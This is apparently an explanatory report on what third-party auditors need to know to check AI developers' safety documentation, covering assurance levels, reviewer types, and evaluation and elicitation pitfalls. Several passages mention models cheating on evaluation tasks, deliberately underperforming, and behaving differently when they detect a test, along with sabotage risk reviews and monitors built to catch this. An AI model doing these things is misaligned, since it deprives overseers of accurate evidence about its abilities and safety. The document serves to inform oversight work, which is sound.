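# The competence of third-party auditors who verify AI safety documentation

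## Safety documentation and the people who check it

Safety documentation is the documents in which an AI developer states and supports claims about the safety of its systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all publish such documents. A third-party auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks these claims against evidence and reports a conclusion. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The outside field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman estimated it at a few dozen organizations worldwide. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside verification.

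### The four kinds of document

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which dangers it will measure, which results should cause concern, and how it will respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, centres on a table of capabilities that would call for stronger protection. One row concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these systems, Anthropic pledges to maintain or improve its current safeguards, which include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges). It also expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, which is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by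 using the model or stealing it. It offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

Some of the other thresholds are much harder to check. Anthropic would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubled in pace and automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling. Test scores aren't enough to check the second condition, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

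A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model's release. OpenAI issued the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In a companion page, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people deliberately trying to break the safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers of the card also need OpenAI's framework, which defines the terms used to classify risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra's hacking ability met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, a term that had a definite meaning only because OpenAI had already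 defined it in that framework.

A risk report is broader, because the developer uses it to periodically assess the combined danger from its models. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and a second, of 186 pages, in August. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic promises classifiers among the safeguards in its framework, so during that time the protection was weaker than an outside reader had reason to think.

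A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, trace the form to safety-critical engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argue that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Their document is titled a risk report but is close to a safety case, and the two categories overlap in practice. A safety case should go further than a risk report by letting critics find and dispute each step of the argument.

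### Four jobs under one name

People in this field use the word "audit" for at least four jobs, and someone who is good at one may be of little use at another. The research literature also uses the word loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of work on auditing integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role and that most of the "audits" lacked an external, independent auditor. It concluded that these audits resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

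Testing a model is the most familiar of the jobs. An evaluator gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses to find out what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release. But according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Even with ample time, the results describe the model only under the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make such results informative about any other setting.

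To check whether a developer followed its own framework, an auditor needs dates, records and a copy of the rules in force at the time. Those rules can change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In October 2024, it listed its own lapses from the policy's first year, which suggest what such a check might find. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, which are ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as making many attempts and keeping the best. In another area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. An auditor without technical expertise could confirm the missed deadline, but noticing the missing techniques and judging whether the risk was minimal requires someone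 who has run such evaluations and knows how far a weak one can understate a model's ability.

Auditors may also judge whether a developer's reasoning holds. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator whose full name is Model Evaluation and Threat Research, did this for one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low, relying in part on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that research could accelerate to a dangerous degree well before it was fully automated. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its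 own tests of the model, but found that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be right. Testing the model would not have been enough to find this gap in Anthropic's argument.

Certifying a management system is the type of check furthest removed from the models. The certifier checks whether an organization has the policies, responsibilities and records that a standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. A company can have exemplary procedures and still release a dangerous model, so the certificate is weak evidence about any particular system. It still has some value because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

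### Who the auditors are

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce test models and sometimes review developers' arguments. Commercial evaluators do similar work. The startup Gray Swan, for example, says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*; it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

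Accounting and consulting firms have experience handling clients' confidential records. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Certification bodies check products or organizations against a published standard. Companies will pay for this voluntarily if buyers avoid uncertified products, as consumer goods makers do with Underwriters Laboratories.

Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Public audit offices audit governments, so they deal with AI mainly where the state uses or oversees it. Official recognition as an auditor does not guarantee skill, and a skilled body may lack recognition.

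### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt to say what a proper audit of a leading developer would involve. One of its authors is Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as more of a think tank for promoting audits than an auditor. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well carry out the audits the paper recommends. These organizations could therefore benefit if the proposal is adopted, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

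Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' claims about safety and security and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They use "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so the definition excludes most of the work outsiders were doing when the paper appeared.

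On this account, an audit should cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the risk. An auditor may clear the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may add a new tool or loosen a filter after the test. Safe components may combine into an unsafe system. The company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards) poorly protected.

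Since no single audit could rule all of this out, the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at each higher level cost more, but the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it can support | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance; weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the interface that customers' software uses, with the option of turning safety filters off; the model's written-out reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; gaps between paper and practice; any deliberate concealment |
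| AAL-2, moderate assurance; months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; unredacted safety cases; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | Trouble in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance; several years | All models in full, training data and safety-related internal messages, with authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself; compromised hardware |
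| AAL-4, very high assurance; continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; facilities and staff at short notice, through several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The last column matters most to anyone who relies on an audit. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call work of this depth an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. Brundage and colleagues used their own judgment to list what each level can catch, drawing on practice in other industries. Their price estimates are even less certain. With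 "very high uncertainty", they put an AAL-1 engagement at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and higher levels at several million dollars a year.

The paper said that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The best work reached AAL-1, and the paper counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. It estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, the last two only if heavy investment began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

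It is unclear how far practice has moved since. AEF-1 sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access includes source code, training data and conversations with researchers, which on paper looks a lot like AAL-2. But OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to and may withhold information on several grounds, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. Auditors working under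 those terms still have to take a fair amount on trust.

### What an outside opinion is worth

A developer knows its own systems better than any outsider, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues argue, roughly, that company statements benefit from inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often see too little to assess the risk. Even an auditor with both independence and enough access needs to know what to check and how to judge the evidence. Anyone reading the survey data could have found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's February report, but only if they thought to compare the summary with the responses. Recognizing that the survey would have been weak evidence even with the correct count required more expertise.

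*Frontier AI Auditing* lists competence among the things a reader must assume. Even at AAL-3, where auditors have years of access and the authority to examine anything, the conclusion depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, puts domain expertise first in its definition of a qualified auditor, ahead of independence and the secure handling of sensitive information. Neither requirement comes with a test for distinguishing a competent auditor from one who merely has the right access. This leaves open what an outsider must know and be able to do before a reader should give their conclusion more weight than the developer's own word.

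## What an auditor must know to check a safety claim

Competence is the knowledge, skill, methods and resources an auditor needs to find material flaws, meaning flaws that would change a reader's conclusion about safety. Hardly anyone would call a wrong date on the cover of a system card material. But if a developer ran its biology tests with the safety filters on and then reported that the model knew little biology, that flaw could overturn the card's main conclusion.

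An auditor's competence always depends on the claim being checked. Someone who can find the weak point in a company's account of its cybersecurity may not be able to follow its account of biology. Degrees and a good reputation are evidence of competence, but an auditor with both can still miss the flaw.

The definition of competence must also include recognizing sound claims, because an auditor who objected to everything would find every flaw but be useless. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses both kinds of error. Wrongly clearing a company creates a false sense of security, and wrongly faulting one exposes it to undeserved criticism.

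### Competence, independence, access and public mandate

Before an auditor reports a flaw, the evidence of it has to be among the things the auditor can examine, the auditor has to notice it, and the auditor has to be willing to say so. As a formula:

chance of reporting the flaw = chance of seeing the evidence × chance of noticing the flaw in it × chance of reporting what one has noticed

Auditors need access to see the evidence, competence to notice flaws, and independence to report them. A public mandate, which is legal authority to audit, can widen access and protect auditors who publish bad news, but it can't give them the competence to notice flaws.

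Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of getting access to the evidence of a flaw, a 50% chance of then noticing the flaw, and a 90% chance of reporting it once noticed. The auditor then reports the flaw 36% of the time. Perfect independence, which would make reporting certain, would raise that only to 40%, while raising the chance of noticing to 90% would raise it to about 65%. These numbers are invented, and with different ones, access or independence could be the main limit. Real numbers would have to come from tests in which someone plants known flaws. A clean report from such an auditor can be weak evidence of safety. If one claim in five had a material flaw and the auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 14%.

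The factors overlap. A skilled auditor knows which records to ask for, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may stop looking before finding a problem to report. But each factor has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is weak.

When a developer pays a virologist to review its biology tests, the payment may affect what she writes, however well she knows the subject. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they watch what they say because they hope the companies will invite them again. Evaluators can face this pressure even without a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies, NPR reported, but has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products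 give it a reason to stay on cordial terms.

Removing every such tie would make it harder to find qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The virologist's independence would also be in doubt if she had helped design the tests, because she would be checking her own work. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer who sells the company no other services, including model evaluations. That would protect independence but exclude some of the people who know the models best.

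If a retired judge with no stake in the industry took the virologist's place and read all 186 pages of a risk report carefully, he might catch a contradiction between two chapters. But he could not tell whether a test was too easy or whether the developer used the model badly. His clean report would be honest, and readers might trust it more than the virologist's because he plainly has nothing to gain, which makes an independent generalist a riskier choice than he appears.

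An expert with no conflict of interest can also fail if she has too little information. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if developers report them selectively or obscurely. A biologist who reads only that a model "scored below the expert baseline" can't know who the experts were or how many attempts the model had. Her competence still helps her list what is missing and avoid concluding more than the summary supports. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a digital rights group, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. These disclosures make it much harder for a reader to think an auditor reviewed the tests when she saw only a summary.

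An official may have the power to enter the building, copy any file and question any employee, but have no machine-learning staff. If he asks for "all safety evaluations", he may receive millions of lines of logs, and he won't know to ask whether the tested version had the same tools as the released one. Brundage and colleagues support building up private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise. But even if expert testers find a flaw, the company may release the model anyway. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

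### Taking one claim apart

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model does not reach the company's threshold for biological risk, and that this threshold, like Anthropic's, concerns significant help to people with only basic technical training. The developer's claim depends on several other claims, and different people are good at checking each of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is a useful guide to what the checks involve and the skills they require. It distinguishes between re-running a developer's tests, reviewing the design of those tests, and reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to a conclusion about safety. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so it has an interest in how much outsiders get to see, and it recommends giving them the minimum information necessary.

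An auditor must judge whether the threshold is meaningful, because if the company has set it wrongly, a model can stay below it and still be dangerous. The auditor would want to see the developer's account of how an attack might happen, what stops people from carrying one out today, and how much help from the model counts as "significant". Judging that account requires knowledge of which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and practice in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. An unskilled auditor will tend to accept the threshold because the company published it, and check only that the model's scores fall below it.

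Some thresholds are too loose for even that check. Homewood and colleagues point to the first version of OpenAI's framework (2023), in which the company called its risk levels speculative and expected to keep refining them. Experts may not agree on a better threshold. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Bogen and Matt O'Shaughnessy note that there is little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise. A competent auditor may therefore have to report that informed people would set the threshold elsewhere.

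An auditor must know whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which test designers call construct validity. The Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may reflect general microbiology more than any ability to create a weapon. To tell the difference, an auditor needs the questions, the scoring rules and the developer's reasons for choosing them, and ideally scores from experts and beginners on the same questions. A biologist has to judge whether the questions cover the steps in creating a weapon that hold people back, and a specialist in test design whether the scores distinguish a dangerous model from one that only knows general microbiology.

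An auditor without those skills would probably be impressed by a long, difficult exam, but a model can fail a test that is too hard and still be good enough to help a beginner. It might do badly on obscure facts, for example, yet be very good at working out why an experiment failed. A test that is too easy is misleading too, because every model passes and the developer gets no warning. The Forum also warns about tests that cover factual knowledge but not planning over many steps, and tests that assume only one level of skill in the user.

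An auditor must check that the developer tested the model at full strength, because a low score is informative only if the developer tried hard to get a high one. The evidence is in the transcripts, the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use and the number of attempts it had. Judging this evidence takes an engineer who has done elicitation and knows what a good attempt looks like. Even a capable developer can fall short here. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques.

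An auditor must account for the number of attempts a model gets. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, its average score is 10%, but a user who can recognize a right answer and tries ten times will get one about 65% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. An unskilled auditor would record only the 10%, and might also take a model's refusals to mean that it lacks knowledge. When a developer has trained a model to decline questions about dangerous biology, its refusals show that the training had some effect but are little evidence of what the model knows. The Forum therefore says that outside testers may benefit from a version with limited safety training.

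Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. An auditor should at least look in the transcripts for signs that a model detected the test, although there is no agreed method for correcting a score when those signs appear.

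An auditor must know enough statistics to check whether the developer read the results correctly. Suppose a developer gives 40 beginners a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half use the model and half use only the internet. Four of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant difference. The success rate was four times as high with the model, but the trial was too small to show whether that was luck. An auditor who knows no statistics will wrongly take the developer's report to mean that the model didn't help.

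The Forum lists this error, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among the common flaws in safety reasoning, along with selective use of data and circular arguments. To find these flaws, an auditor needs the raw results, the rules for excluding data, and the decision rule the company set before it saw the scores. When a result falls close to the threshold, the Forum suggests running the test again. Rerunning can't fix a test that measured the wrong thing, but assessors who have done it sometimes find mistakes in the original code or scoring, or find that small changes in a question's wording shift the result.

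An auditor has to work out whether a developer's safety claim depends on safeguards. Strictly speaking, a claim that the model falls below a capability threshold doesn't. As the Forum describes the usual process, a developer first measures what the model can do, then adds and tests protections if the model crosses the threshold. But most readers want to know whether the released product is safe, and the developer may be arguing that it is safe because of its filters. A test with the filters on may support the claim that customers can't get dangerous help, but it doesn't show what a thief could do after copying the model and removing the filters.

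To check the filters, an auditor needs records of earlier attacks, a copy of the system as customers will use it, and evidence about which products the filters cover. Coverage is easy to overlook, and Anthropic missed a gap in its own classifiers for eleven months. The testing requires people who are good at breaking safeguards to work with people who know the subject. The Forum mentions alternative notations for chemical compounds, which a specialist would think to try and a general security tester might not. According to the Forum, protections that stop direct requests may fail against indirect ones, so a novice who sees the model refuse a few obviously dangerous questions can wrongly conclude that the protection works. Counting failed attacks isn't enough either, because attackers aren't a random sample of users and will search for an approach that works.

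### Why competence belongs to a team

Hardly anyone could check every part of a safety claim alone. Machine-learning engineers can tell whether the developer's tests brought out the model's full capabilities. Specialists in test design and statistics can judge what the scores mean, and biologists can judge whether the tasks resemble the real biological threat. Security specialists try to break the protections. The Forum reports that experts who combine strong elicitation skills with deep subject knowledge remain scarce, which is one reason to use a team.

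Auditing is a separate skill from engineering, and technical people often lack it. An auditor traces a figure in a report back to the original record, compares what different employees say, and chooses samples the company can't predict. Auditors also keep notes detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. A skilled engineer may find a weakness in a test but not think to ask whether the company ran other tests and left them out of the report.

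An auditor also needs to understand how organizations work, which is the easiest skill to forget. Homewood and colleagues write that employees might keep quiet in front of a reviewer because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements, or have a financial interest in the company's success. But employees sometimes tell outsiders about problems they haven't raised with their own senior managers. An auditor who knows how to interview staff, and how pay and deadlines affect what they say, can find things that aren't in any document.

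The Center for Democracy and Technology asks for an even wider range of expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio, its September 2026 guidelines for policymakers, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warn that proper evaluation needs experts in everything from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. The guidelines also call for audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. The list of experts is longer than the biology claim requires because the Center is concerned with more kinds of harm. Broadband Breakfast reported the Center's view that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. A team's expertise should fit the claims it is checking. A psychologist would add little to an audit of biological risk but would be essential if a company claimed that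 its chatbot responds safely to suicidal users.

Brundage and colleagues ask for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organization can't supply it all. Even a team with all this expertise can miss a flaw if spotting it takes knowledge from more than one field. Suppose a biologist marks a model's answers as too vague to be dangerous, not knowing that the developer had trained the model to be vague on that subject. The engineer who does know may never read the answers, since he assumes that biology is her job. Someone has to understand enough of every part of the audit to see how the parts fit together, and has to take responsibility for the conclusion.

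### Who could check a company against its own rules

Homewood and colleagues discuss a narrower task than checking the biology claim. In what they call a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company is doing what its safety framework requires. An adequacy review would assess whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to control the risk. The distinction matters to anyone reading the result because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

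They rate six kinds of organization that might do a compliance review. "Big Four" means the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Possible reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
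| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Each type of auditor that could check a safety claim lacks something the job requires. The Big Four have responsible AI teams, but these rarely work on the most advanced models, and partners with experience in this work may not exist yet. Evaluators such as METR know the models well but are small, and had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Consulting firms don't usually offer this kind of structured review. Specialist AI auditors are used to checking products that other companies build on top of the models, and their security is comparatively weak because their usual clients don't demand much. Security auditors can find vulnerabilities in a computer system but may know less about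 how a company governs itself. Lawyers are skilled at interviews and internal investigations but seldom have to turn a company's policy into steps that someone can check.

The ratings are the authors' coarse judgments from May 2025. METR has since reviewed part of a risk report for Anthropic, though it was judging an argument more than checking compliance. METR was also among the authors' affiliations, so the paper is partly a self-assessment by potential auditors. The general pattern is still believable. No kind of organization scored high on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews, the two columns that matter most for finding a flaw. Reputation matters separately, because it affects whether readers believe the reviewer.

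For this reason Homewood and colleagues favour combinations, such as an accounting firm that hires an evaluator as a subcontractor. These arrangements make contracts more complicated and make it less clear who is responsible if the review turns out to be wrong.

They then describe three versions of the review. In the minimalist version, a Big Four firm works alone and relies on high-level documents such as organization charts and board minutes. It grades the company directly against the wording of the framework. The company announces that a review took place, does not delay anything if the result is bad, and has no schedule for the next review.

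A more ambitious company would add an evaluation firm, let the reviewers interview staff and read internal procedures, and translate the main commitments into specific checks. It would repeat the review every year, publish the overall result and give a summary to key outsiders. It would also hold back certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complied in a few key areas. In the comprehensive version, the company would also add experts in several fields and give reviewers access to technical evidence such as system logs and evaluation results. It would publish the summary and share the details privately.

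Homewood and colleagues present these as options for companies with different priorities. They concede that high-level documents give only limited assurance, which seems to understate the problem. A reviewer who sees only organization charts and board minutes has almost none of the evidence that the biology claim depends on, and an accounting firm working alone would have trouble interpreting that evidence if it had it. Such a review could confirm that the company has a safety committee, but if the company announced that it had passed an independent review, many readers would assume that the review had confirmed much more.

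### Is audit skill plus a written standard enough?

A sceptic could reply that all this expertise is unnecessary. Financial auditors examine insurers and mining companies without being actuaries or geologists. They follow accounting standards and a disciplined method, and hire a specialist when they get stuck. Perhaps AI needs only a good standard and people trained to apply it. The argument has three premises:

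1. Experts can write down in advance what adequate evidence for a safety claim looks like.
2. A trained auditor can tell whether a developer's evidence meets that description without being an expert in the subject.
3. If the evidence meets the description, the claim is probably true.

A written method can help people find faults they might otherwise miss. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) reports early evidence that a written assurance framework was usable in different organizations and helped identify problems specific to the systems under review, which included an allocation tool at a public agency. A tool of that kind has a fairly definite job, so an auditor can ask whether it does the job well and fairly. But a general-purpose model has no definite job, and the biology claim is about what strangers might manage to do with it.

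Experts would struggle to describe good evidence in advance because the science of AI evaluation is immature. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains notoriously difficult, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for evaluating the most dangerous capabilities, which makes results hard to compare. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Experts could still write a standard today, but parts of it would be guesses, and some would go out of date quickly.

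Whether a non-expert could apply the standard depends on its wording. If it requires "adequate elicitation", the auditor needs an engineer's judgment to decide what is adequate. A non-expert could check a requirement of "at least ten attempts per question", but a developer could comply with ten careless attempts. A more precise rule is easier to check, but also easier to satisfy without serving its purpose. O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the Center's guidelines, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment's purpose is to meet a legal requirement. The guidelines cite a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

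The last premise, that a claim is probably true if the evidence meets the standard, is the weakest. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes current practice as thin and heavily reliant on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests that reveal little about real-world performance. A developer could run every required test properly and still know little about what will happen after release. Still, Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has. Alex Mallen, who has doubts about such results, also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. An auditor must be an expert to judge which results deserve that much confidence.

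Even a team of biologists and engineers can't work out the right answer about biological risk if nobody can measure it well. But they can recognize that the evidence falls short of the claim and say how far. Someone working only from a checklist can't see this gap, because the documentation may still satisfy every item.

The sceptic's better argument is that much of an audit doesn't involve judging risk. Checking records and controls takes less technical skill. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a safety case should stay accurate after release. The controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer answers yes or no for each control. An experienced auditor with no background in AI could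 do this well, perhaps better than an engineer.

Checking whether a company's safety controls are in place takes some skill. If five of 100 controls are missing, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 32% chance of missing all five. A good auditor will know this and take a larger sample or look harder at the controls that matter most. If the company writes the list of controls without technical help, it may leave out the ones that would have caught a serious failure. A control can also be in place without being effective. For example, a quarterly review may have taken place with nobody in the room who understood the threats.

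For the biology claim, an auditor of records could establish that the company tested the same version it released, ran its tests before deciding to release, and copied the scores correctly into the system card. These checks are useful, and leaving them to generalists would save scarce experts for the rest. But the auditor should sign only for those checks. People who have worked on such problems themselves should judge whether the threshold makes sense, whether the tests measure the danger, whether the developer tried hard enough, whether the numbers support the conclusion, and whether the filters would stop a determined attacker.

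## How AI evaluators have gained their expertise

AI evaluation has no established training route, so the people who can judge a threshold or spot weak elicitation have mostly learned on the job. METR has published an unusually full record of this learning, including accounts of its own mistakes. Its staff have learned by building tests, bringing in people who have worked for developers, reviewing one company's documents several times, and working inside AI companies.

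### Building tests and hiring people

METR's best-known tests measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Building such tests teaches an evaluator how a score can mislead. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that Opus 4 might reliably manage hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as running the model a thousand times and taking the most common answer. It added that this hardly changed the risk, because the set-up would be impractical and a model that could do an hour's work would probably still be far from able to carry out serious sabotage. Someone who had only read Anthropic's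 scores would have had trouble raising this objection or judging how little it mattered.

Evaluators have also had to learn how models cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). By early 2026, METR had improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance (METR, 2026).

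A test suite becomes less useful as models improve, so the evaluator has to keep replacing it. When METR (2026) ran its time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's detection methods and on how it treated what they caught. Tools built for one purpose also may not suit another. During the 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with examples of model misbehavior it had already collected, but decided against it because the behaviors did not match the ones Anthropic was looking for.

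Evaluators can pass on some of this knowledge through software. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, and at least one government unit uses it. But a new user still has to know which evaluation to run and what could be wrong with the result.

An auditor that hires from a developer gains knowledge that would otherwise take years to collect. METR recruited the economist Tom Cunningham, who had most recently worked as a data scientist at OpenAI (METR, 2025). A former employee may know which records a company keeps and which figures its staff distrust, but may also have friends there or still own its shares. Such a hire can therefore improve an auditor's competence while weakening its independence.

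People also move from evaluators to developers, which need skilled testers for their own work. A company that can offer shares will usually outbid a nonprofit that depends on donors, and the nonprofit then loses whatever its former employee had not written down or taught to someone else. METR also recruits from leading PhD programs and has hired some of its strongest contractors full-time, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). These recruits may cost less than a developer's senior staff, but most will have to learn how a developer works after they arrive.

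### Reviewing one developer again and again

METR officially began reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on August 20, 2025, and published its review on October 28. A small team saw the report with and without redactions, along with a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams. The METR reviewers also saw sample data from Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's capabilities.

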